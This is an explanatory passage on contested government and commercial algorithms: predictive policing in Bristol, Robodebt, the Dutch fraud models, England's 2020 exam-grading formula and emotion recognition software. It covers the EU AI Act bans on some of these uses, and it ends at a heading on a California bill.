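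The Offender Management App is still in use, and its figures are better. About three-quarters of the people it flags offend, according to data from July 2025, but it misses two-thirds of those who offend. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked in early 2024 whether he was on it. The police refused to say, and confirmed that he was only months later, after he had hired solicitors. He had been convicted of assault after striking an officer at a 2017 protest, though the officer accepted that it appeared to be an accident. In 2025 the force told him that he had a profile but no score, because nothing had linked him to an offence in the past two years. His lawyers have told the force that he intends to bring a legal challenge.

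The force's website says a dedicated ethics group reviews every data science project, but a spokesperson told the reporters that the group had never met because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. The force now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models. Bristol City Council still scores teenagers on their risk of leaving school without work, training or a college place.

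### What the European ban covers

The European Union went further than any American city by banning one kind of crime forecast in all its member states. The ban is one of several in the AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, and it took effect in February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

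Few of the systems that drew protest would clearly fall under the EU AI Act's ban. PredPol scored squares on a map, and the ban covers only predictions about people, so forecasts of places remain lawful, as Thomas points out. LASER ranked people, but it used a hand-written checklist that may not count as AI under the Act, and it drew on arrests and gun records as well as gang membership. Chicago's first list comes closest, because it judged people by who had been arrested with them. But a police force could add a person's own convictions to the inputs and argue that the score no longer relied solely on profiling. The Act also exempts national security uses.

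The ban is worded narrowly because a total ban would also have covered investigators who use software to sift evidence against a known suspect. The word "solely" exempts that work, but it also makes it fairly easy for a police force to keep a contested model. Systems that predict individual offending but fall outside the ban are high-risk under the Act and subject to assessment duties.

### Britain invests again

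Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent ban. In June 2024 a coalition of 17 British civil society groups called for one, but the government has since increased its spending on police AI. In 2026 it created PoliceAI, a body with £75 million to help the 43 police forces of England and Wales adopt AI tools. The College of Policing, which sets standards for those forces, hosts it. The college's chief executive, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset when the force built many of its models. In 2019 he promised that predictive analytics would drive every part of the force within 12 months.

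Marsh now says that AI should be "injected like heroin" into police work. He also says that the college is examining about 100 tools already in use, including predictive ones, and will evaluate them rigorously before spreading those that work. That would be an improvement on Bristol, where a serious review came seven years after the launch and the reviewers could not find the code. But testing whether a tool works will not settle the 2021 reviewers' question about public trust.

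In September 2026, by contrast, five police forces in the East Midlands prepared to leave a pilot of software from Palantir, the American data company whose platform Los Angeles had used to run LASER (Amin 2026, *Revealed*). The regional unit in charge of the pilot had decided not to take it forward.

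## Benefit, fraud and exam-grading algorithms, 2015 to 2023

Critics of crime forecasting could point to skewed records and poor predictions, but governments have also lost public acceptance for systems built on very simple arithmetic. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly pay evenly over the year and billed them for supposed overpayments of benefits. It took more than four years to stop. In 2020, England graded school-leavers using schools' past results and teachers' rankings of pupils, then dropped the method four days after publishing the grades. In the Netherlands, two systems that did use risk models to look for fraud ended for quite different reasons.

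### How Robodebt created a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depended on what they had earned in it. The tax office held earnings figures from employers, usually covering a much longer period. Before Robodebt, the department had long compared the two as a starting point for finding people who had under-reported. Staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each year, contacted the people concerned and could ask employers for details.

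The new scheme automated the process and moved the burden of proof onto recipients. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, drawn from the official inquiry, the department identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It told people to go online and explain the difference between their reported income and their employer's total, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not reply, or could not produce details the system accepted, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as undeclared. The department often added a 10% penalty. It then collected the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or through debt collectors.

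For example, a person might earn A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the software counts A$13,000 of undeclared earnings during the time on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would cut it to A$50. The person would then appear to owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, plus a penalty of A$585.

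The same calculation is correct for someone who earned a steady A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming for half the year. Both people have the same annual total, so it can't be used to distinguish them. An expert who reported to the inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the share of people on benefits with stable incomes ranged from under 3% to 10%, depending on the type of payment. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

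### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

The scheme was part of a package in the May 2015 budget that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Scott Morrison, who had become social services minister in December 2014, described himself as a "strong welfare cop on the beat". *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), a lecture by a barrister who assisted the inquiry, explains that averaging promised to make overpayments easier to calculate and to find far more of them. It adds that nobody seems to have asked why the department was not already using averaging if the idea was so good.

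One reason was that the law did not allow it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that the legislation required officials to work from a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials advised Morrison in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing and agreed that they should develop the idea further. Less than a week later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary and that the way officials assessed income would not change. It did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

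The inquiry, a Royal Commission that reported in July 2023, found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the inquiry. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials as they prepared the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

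A second warning then came from a pilot. According to the Royal Commission, its results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong because they relied on averaging. The department went ahead, and by the end of 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 letters a week, according to the Law Society Journal.

### The government's defence of Robodebt

Around Christmas 2016, newspapers reported complaints about Robodebt and a young man's suicide. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, defended the scheme on television as a way of protecting public money. A Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff could not check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied. Tudge's office had a reply ready within 15 minutes that did not address the wrong debts. The evidence given to the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule, according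 to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

The department's better argument was that averaging was the best evidence available, and that it averaged only when people had failed to provide anything else. Some overpayments were also real. About 200,000 people in the later class action had debts that officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records, so the matching was of some use for finding cases to investigate. But a person's failure to provide records was not evidence of what they had earned. Someone who had lost five-year-old payslips received the same bill as someone who was hiding wages, and the projected savings depended on having few staff to tell the two apart.

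The government's strongest support came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department resumed it after a pause for improvements. Before the Ombudsman reached that view, Social Services officials had concealed what their 2014 advice meant and wrongly claimed that the scheme had since been adjusted to meet it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

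Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. On 8 March 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging was unlawful, but the decision covered only one person's debt, and the department kept using averaging for others. One of the department's own lawyers, Mark Gladman, told the inquiry that he had also raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

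In 2019 a university student, helped by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged the scheme in the Federal Court. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The student's case and a second one succeeded late that year, and the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million. According to AAP, the government had planned to save A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

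### Two Dutch systems that people often confuse

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch public bodies combine personal records from many government databases and run a risk model that flagged people investigators might want to check for benefit, allowance or tax fraud. An alert did not by itself stop anyone's benefits. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised the system in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to Dutch News' *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

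People had no easy way of finding out that the model had flagged them, so most of those who sued were organisations. They were a human rights lawyers' committee, two civil liberties groups, an association of independent therapists and a national council representing benefit claimants. The other two were individuals. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, supported them with a brief. According to Liberties' summary, *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the main objections were that nobody could check the system and that it risked stigmatising residents of the "problem neighbourhoods" where authorities used it.

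The government replied that it had a duty to fight fraud, and that publishing the model's indicators would help people avoid them. The Hague District Court accepted much of this argument on 5 February 2020. Its *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) agrees that the state should use new technology against fraud, but holds that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The law had too few safeguards, and because the model was secret, neither the court nor the people flagged could verify how it worked. The judges did not decide whether SyRI was accurate, or find that it had discriminated against anybody.

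The childcare-benefits scandal involved a different agency and model. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate, and officials reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model gave applicants a higher score if they were not Dutch citizens. Foreign parents did need the right to live in the country to qualify, but the authority could check that in residence records instead of relying on nationality, which was a poor indicator of residence rights and an even worse one of honesty.

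The score affected which parents officials checked, but the rules they then applied made the consequences harsh. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead the authority to demand the whole year's allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros, and to treat the parents as fraudsters. More than 20,000 families were wrongly accused, and some lost their homes, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. An unbiased model would have spread the harm more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents but would not have reduced it.

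Dutch ministers had justified strict enforcement as protection against organised fraud. That defence collapsed in December 2020, when a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. Yet the data protection authority later reported that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a commission was still calling for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

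### England's exam grades

On 18 March 2020 the English government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, wrote in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* that students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. The grades mattered most at A level, the exams that decide university places. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for every student and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it designed a statistical model to bring results into line with earlier years.

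For most classes the model ignored the predicted grades. It worked out what share of the school's students should get each grade in the subject, using the formula

share = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who got that grade over the previous three years. Both q and p are predictions based on the exams students took at 16, q for this year's students and p for the earlier ones. The variable r is the proportion of this year's students whose results from those exams were available.

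Suppose 10% of a school's past students got the top grade, A*. Based on earlier exam results, 15% of this year's students would be expected to get one, compared with 12% of the past students, and 80% of this year's students have earlier results on record. Ofqual's formula then gives the school 10% + 0.8 × 3%, or 12.4%, which is about three A* grades in a class of 25. The top three students in the teacher's ranking get an A* and the fourth does not, whatever grades the teacher predicted. Ofqual also made national adjustments that could move students close to a grade boundary. If nobody at the school had earned an A* in three years and this year's intake was similar, even an outstanding student would probably miss one. If one past student in 25 had failed, somebody in this year's class was likely to fail too.

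The method is unreliable for very small classes, because one student in a class of four accounts for 25% of the results. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades where the typical class had five students or fewer, blended them with the model's grades between five and 15, and relied on the model above 15. This made statistical sense, but it favored private schools. They had more of the small classes, and teachers' grades were on average more generous than the model's. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

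Results came out on 13 August. The model had set about 39% of A-level grades, roughly 280,000, below the teachers' predictions. Most fell by one grade, but about 3.5% fell by two or more. Ofqual had told schools that the method would produce the ["fairest possible results"](Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020)).

That defence was reasonable for the country as a whole, because national results stayed close to those of earlier years, but it meant little to a student who had lost a university place because of how earlier students at the same school had done in 2018. Students had no right to appeal against their teacher's ranking. On 15 August, Ofqual published a route for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew it within hours.

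Students protested outside the education department, and lawyers threatened court action. On 17 August, two days after ruling out a U-turn, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, abandoned the model.

### Why England took days and the others took years

Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns against algorithms begin when somebody outside the organisation notices the harm, and that the speed of a reversal depends partly on how visible the system and the criticism of it are. The four systems differ greatly in visibility.

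| System | From launch to reversal | How people learned of the harm | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | A private debt notice | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| SyRI | 2014 to 2020 | Mostly they did not | A human rights ruling |
| Dutch childcare model | 2013 to 2021 | A private demand for repayment | Press reports and a parliamentary inquiry |
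| A-level grades | 13 to 17 August 2020 | A published grade on results day | Protests and political pressure |

English students got their results on the same morning, knew one another and could compare their grades with what their teachers had expected. Robodebt notices went to individuals at home and looked like accusations. Many recipients felt ashamed, and they needed old payslips to see that the figure was wrong. In early 2017, volunteers set up a website, Not My Debt, to collect recipients' stories. In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez spotted a pattern because many of the affected parents had used the same childminding agency.

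England's exam algorithm was also easier to abandon than Robodebt. Teachers had already submitted grades that could replace the algorithm's, and universities needed an answer within days. Ending Robodebt meant replacing savings that Australia had already counted in its budget and admitting that it owed refunds. The students also had parents of every income, including many whom politicians were anxious not to upset, whereas politicians had spent years describing benefit claimants as possible cheats.

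The law was slow to help the people who depended on it most. Australian tribunals could correct only one debt at a time, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach to repayments for years. Home-care recipients in Arkansas won in court, but only on whether the state had given proper notice. England's government dropped its exam-grading model before any judge had ruled on whether it was lawful, so the quick reversal reflected a loss of legitimacy rather than a legal defeat.

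### Paying people back

The harm was easiest to repair in England. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The government also lifted its cap on university places, though some courses had already filled. Using the higher grade caused the jump in results that the model had been meant to prevent. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that schools with weaker past results had the largest increases, probably because their students had more room to move up. This does not mean that their teachers were less honest, but the increases make it hard for employers and universities to compare the class of 2020 with the class of 2019.

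The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and cancelled many of their debts. It could pay this lump sum without a long investigation, but assessing each family's actual losses took years because a wrongful demand for repayment could lead to eviction, divorce or unemployment.

Australia cancelled the unlawful debts and refunded the A$751 million it had collected, which was possible because its records showed who had paid and how much. A class action then brought A$112 million more, under A$300 on average for each of the about 394,000 people who qualified. In approving that settlement, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and said that one should usually choose a "stuff up" over a conspiracy as the explanation (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021).

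The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme obtained more than 900,000 documents and questioned over 100 witnesses. Its evidence let the claimants argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia replaced the old settlement with a larger one, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier payments. The judge called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

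Under the new settlement, people who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or have their case assessed individually, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Some relatives of people whose deaths were linked to a debt can also claim for the first time. Unlike the old settlement, this one requires people to register, and only about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily (2026). That is at most 29% of the people with unlawful debts. People get nothing if officials calculated their debts from their payslips, however distressing the letters were.

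According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for full compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the underlying rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body to audit such decisions. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations fully or in principle. Holding individuals to account has proved harder. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use the key admissions they had made to its investigators.

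## Emotion recognition, from basic-emotion theory to the 2026 laws

Emotion recognition software estimates people's feelings from signs such as facial expression and tone of voice, and companies have sold it to employers, schools and advertisers. The main dispute is whether it is valid, because psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about a person's feelings. Its errors are also harder to prove than Robodebt's. People could disprove a false debt notice if they still had their old payslips, but nobody has a comparable record of what they felt during a job interview or a lesson.

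### Six emotions and a code for the face

The early products drew on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who built on Darwin's idea that facial expressions evolved as a means of communication. According to *From seeing to showing*, a paper on how people produce emotional expressions, Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise certain expressions, and he called the emotions behind them basic. These are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and more complex emotions are supposed to be combinations of them.

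Ekman's best-known evidence came from the South Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders when he and Wallace Friesen studied them in the late 1960s. The researchers told people a short story, for example about the death of a child, and asked which of a few photographed faces matched it. Most people picked the face that Ekman expected, though they often confused fear with surprise. Agreement was fairly easy because people chose from only a few photographs and the story named the emotion. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that people in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful as a threat.

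In 1978 Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks facial movement into about 40 "action units", each produced by one or a few muscles. A trained coder watches a video frame by frame and notes which units are active and how strongly. Basic-emotion theory links certain combinations of units to certain feelings.

| Emotion | Typical combination of movements |
|---|---|
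| Happiness | Cheeks raised, corners of the lips pulled up |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised, brows drawn together, corners of the lips pulled down |
| Surprise | Brows raised, upper eyelids raised, jaw dropped |
| Anger | Brows lowered, eyelids raised and tightened, lips tightened |

Two coders can check each other's work on the movements, and trained coders agree fairly well. The first column reflects a theory about what the movements mean, and a researcher can use the coding system without accepting that theory.

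### From a camera image to an emotion label

Coding the facial movements in one minute of video by hand can take more than an hour, so there was a clear reason to automate it. A typical system first finds the face in the image and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then uses those points and the texture of the skin to estimate which movements are present. A rule or a trained classifier turns the movements into a score for each emotion, such as 0.7 for anger. Many newer systems skip the coding and use a neural network trained to go straight from the picture to the emotion label.

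The software infers feeling from expression in its last step. A person can look at the same frame to check whether the software has correctly detected lowered brows. But checking whether the face belongs to an angry person requires other evidence of anger, which training data rarely includes. The pictures usually show actors posing an emotion or faces that paid workers have labelled. FER-2013, a widely used set of about 36,000 small images, came from web searches for emotion words, and people who tried to label the images agreed with its labels only about 65% of the time.

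When a vendor reports 90% accuracy on labeled photographs, it means that its software chose the same label as the human labelers 90% of the time. If the labelers misread certain faces, a model can score well by making the same mistakes. A recidivism score at least predicts an event that someone later records, however imperfectly, while emotion recognition software uses a stranger's opinion of a photograph as a proxy for what the person felt.

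### What the sellers promised

Some of the earliest work was meant to help autistic people. At Cambridge and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rana el Kaliouby worked on a wearable camera that would tell the wearer how the person opposite seemed to be reacting. In 2009 el Kaliouby and the MIT professor Rosalind Picard founded Affectiva to commercialise this kind of research. Its main business became testing advertisements by recording viewers' faces through webcams.

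The original idea has some experimental support. In a randomised trial of 71 autistic children, published in 2019, Catalin Voss and colleagues gave some families smart glasses that identified other people's facial expressions and turned recognising them into a game. Children who used the glasses alongside their usual therapy improved more on a standard measure of social behaviour than those who had only the usual therapy. The trial was small, and the ratings came from parents who knew which treatment their child had received. Mistakes by the software also mattered unusually little in this setting, because a wrong label gave a child and a parent something to talk about and did not lead to anyone losing a job or a school place.

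HireVue, a Utah company that runs recorded video interviews, promised fairer and faster hiring. Every candidate answered the same questions on camera, and software compared the answers with those of people who had gone on to do well in the job. An employer might reasonably hope that this would be better than a tired recruiter who prefers people from their own university. In October 2019 Drew Harwell reported in the Washington Post that more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, used the system, and that it had analysed more than a million job seekers. Facial movements could make up 29% of a candidate's score.

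HireVue used the same facial coding as the emotion products but predicted job performance directly, without necessarily identifying an emotion first. This avoided the weak inference from expression to emotion, but the inference from expression to performance was also weak, because any link between raised cheeks and good sales figures might reflect who had been hired in the past. Candidates could not find out which movements had counted against them.

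Emotion recognition was also marketed to schools. In 2018 Chinese media reported that a school in Hangzhou was scanning its pupils' faces every 30 seconds and sorting their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and disappointed. Supporters said this would show teachers when a class was losing interest. Pupils told reporters they had started pretending to pay attention. If many pupils did this, the system was changing the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

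### The warning from American airports

The US government had already paid for a large programme based on a similar inference. From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, and to send those who showed enough of these signs to extra screening. Ekman had advised on the programme, which used no software.

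In November 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended limiting future funding for the programme, which had by then cost about $900 million. The auditors examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance or slightly better. The auditors also found that officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked, which made it doubtful that all officers were applying the same standard.

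The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, citing its own 2011 study, in which the programme found more high-risk passengers than random checks did. The auditors thought the study's methods were too weak to support this. In 2017 they examined the sources the TSA had cited for its revised list of 36 behaviours, and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. By the time companies were selling automated emotion recognition to employers, the government had spent ten years failing to show that trained people could do a closely related task. Software might still have succeeded, since it can measure movements that people miss, but buyers should have asked for evidence that those movements reveal emotion.

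### How often a scowl means anger

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) was the most influential criticism. Its five authors, who came from different traditions, reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on the six emotions commonly linked to particular facial expressions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, lead author Lisa Feldman Barrett said that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. At other times they might cry, smile or widen their eyes, and people also scowl when they are concentrating.

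Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But such a link can still be too weak for a vendor to tell from one person's face what they are feeling.

An invented example shows how weak a sign of anger a scowl can be. Suppose a camera samples a call-centre worker at 2,000 moments, and the worker is angry in 100 of them. At Barrett's rate, the worker scowls in 25 of those 100. Suppose the worker also scowls in 5% of the other 1,900 moments, or 95 times, because of glare on the screen or a difficult form. Software that detected every scowl without error and reported each one as anger would be right 25 times out of 120, or about 21% of the time, and would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments. Better cameras would not help, because the software in this example already detects scowls perfectly.

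Even actors portraying an emotion do not all make the expected face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with even moderately consistent facial movements. Viewers also judged the same face differently once they had read the scenario. Barrett was one of the researchers, so the study is not an independent check on the 2019 review, but it used a different kind of evidence.

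Barrett's favourite illustration is a close-up of Serena Williams, whose expression could easily be taken for a scream of terror. The full picture in *Context Reconsidered* shows her triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Most emotion recognition systems first crop the image to the face, which removes the context a person would need to read the expression correctly.

Other emotions may not be detectable from the face. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, jealousy, envy and regret seem to lack a distinctive expression, and pride and shame show in the body. The paper treats an expression as a signal that evolved only where showing the emotion to others did more good than harm. By the same reasoning, an employee who is angry with a manager has good reason to hide it, so workplaces are probably among the worst places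 to read feelings from faces.

### The case for a reliable signal

According to the Association for Psychological Science, the emotion researchers Jessica Tracy, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and Dacher Keltner argued in a reply published alongside the 2019 review that most scientists think facial expressions are meaningful, even if they do not match six emotions one to one. They proposed measuring many more emotions and combining the face with the voice, head movements and posture. For example, an embarrassed smile differs from a happy one partly because the person looks down and away. On this view, the early products used too few signals and too few categories, and better ones could do much more.

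In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and colleagues published supporting evidence in *Nature*. They used a neural network to classify 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and looked at which expressions went with which situations, such as weddings, sport or fireworks. About 70% of the pattern was the same across 12 world regions, which is hard to explain if expressions are mostly local convention.

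The study linked expressions to situations, though, and had no data on what anyone in the videos was feeling. The network had also learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, so it applied one group's reading of faces to people worldwide. Cowen later founded Hume AI, which sells software that detects and expresses emotion.

The two sides disagree less about the products than their exchange might suggest. A pattern found across millions of videos can be far too weak to support a decision about one employee at a given moment. Neither side has shown that software can reliably identify what a particular worker feels.

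### Different readings of Black and white faces

If the labels come from human raters, the software may also pick up their prejudices. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran the official photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, rated Black players as about twice as angry as white players on average, and still rated them angrier when both smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as about three times as contemptuous, and the gap was concentrated in photographs with ambiguous expressions.

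The comparison does not depend on knowing what the players felt, because there is no obvious reason why Black players would have been twice as angry as their white teammates when the team photographer took their picture. The study covered only two services and men in one profession, and both companies could have changed their models since. The result is still serious for any employer, because a hiring or monitoring tool with this fault would rate Black staff lower than white colleagues with the same expression.

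### HireVue, Microsoft and the British regulator

The sellers soon began to retreat. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. HireVue stopped including facial analysis in new assessments in 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. It said that for most jobs, visual data was much less connected to performance than what candidates said, particularly as language-analysis software improved. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Wired that the feature had added some value for customers but was not worth the concern it caused.

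HireVue gave both a technical and a reputational reason for dropping facial analysis, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. If the technical reason is true, candidates were judged for several years partly on facial movements that gave employers little information. HireVue kept the product, which continued to score the content of candidates' answers.

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers the parts of its Face service, which it sold to other companies, that inferred emotional states, gender, age and similar attributes. Existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft's explanation was close to the psychologists' criticism. Natasha Crampton, who led its work on responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people, and privacy. The company kept the ability for some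 accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people, who can ask a friend whether the app's description of them is right.

In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, warned organisations against using emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said of the technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the office had yet to see one that met data protection requirements. The warning had no legal force of its own, but British companies could infer from it that the office would probably rule against them if someone complained.

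### Multimodal models

Two years after Microsoft's withdrawal, emotion recognition reappeared in a different kind of product. In May 2024, during a live demo of GPT-4o, an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone at his own face and asked the model to identify his emotions. GPT-4o is multimodal, meaning it handles images and sound as well as text, so users did not have to buy a separate emotion service.

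Such models do well on the old test. In a 2025 study, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues showed three of them photographs of actors posing standard expressions. GPT-4o and a version of Google's Gemini matched the intended label about 85% of the time, roughly as well as people do. This is impressive for systems not built for the task, but posed photographs are the easiest case, and the correct answer is still the emotion the actor was told to show.

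The models of early 2025 did less well on realistic material. They did far worse than people on EmoBench-M (Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses video with speech and includes conversations and humour. Newer models are much more capable in general, so they have probably closed some of that gap.

Results were different on tests that used text. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models standard tests of emotional intelligence, which involve judging what a person in a described situation is likely to feel or what would help. The models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. This fits Barrett's view that context provides much of the information. A multimodal model given information about what has just happened to someone can guess their feelings better than software given only a cropped face. It still has no access to the feelings themselves, and an employer who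 supplied enough context for a good guess would also collect far more information about the employee.

### The European ban at work and in education

The European Union's AI Act is the first major law to ban some emotion recognition outright. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives as examples a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger and a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers.

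Much of the detail about the ban comes from guidelines that the European Commission published two days after it took effect (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace and admissions as part of education. The ban would therefore cover HireVue's old facial analysis if a court decided that it inferred emotions, which is debatable because it predicted performance.

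The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and an employer cannot rely on it to monitor stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an airline can monitor a pilot for tiredness. Software may also detect a smile, provided it does not conclude that the person is happy.

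This last distinction also separates facial coding from basic-emotion theory. It makes sense scientifically but may be difficult to enforce, because a manager who is told that an employee smiled in 4% of calls can infer the employee's emotions without the software.

The ban applies only to biometric data, meaning information derived from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice, so an employer may still use software that looks for anger in employees' written messages. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how the ban applies when emotion detection is a secondary feature, as in a meeting transcription tool that can also comment on the mood. This matters more now that general-purpose models can do both.

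The Act bans the software at work but leaves it legal in shops. Its preamble cites the weak scientific basis, limited reliability and risk of discrimination, but these objections apply wherever anyone uses the software. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power, which helps explain the distinction. A customer can usually walk out of a shop, while an employee who refuses to be monitored may lose a job. This objection is about legitimacy, so it would apply even to software that worked perfectly. Perfect accuracy might make things worse for employees, because they could no longer keep their feelings to themselves.

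In 2021, EU data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a general ban with exceptions for health and research. Lawmakers instead adopted a narrower ban and classed most other emotion recognition as high-risk, so it is allowed if it meets requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

An earlier case showed that existing law could also apply to emotion recognition. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority penalised Budapest Bank for analysing emotions in recorded customer calls, which affected both callers and staff. It ordered the bank to stop the analysis and stressed that employees were in a vulnerable position. The authority relied on general data protection rules, so a bank that uses similar software on customers today cannot assume it is safe merely because Article 5(1)(f) covers only staff and students.

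### California's AB 1883

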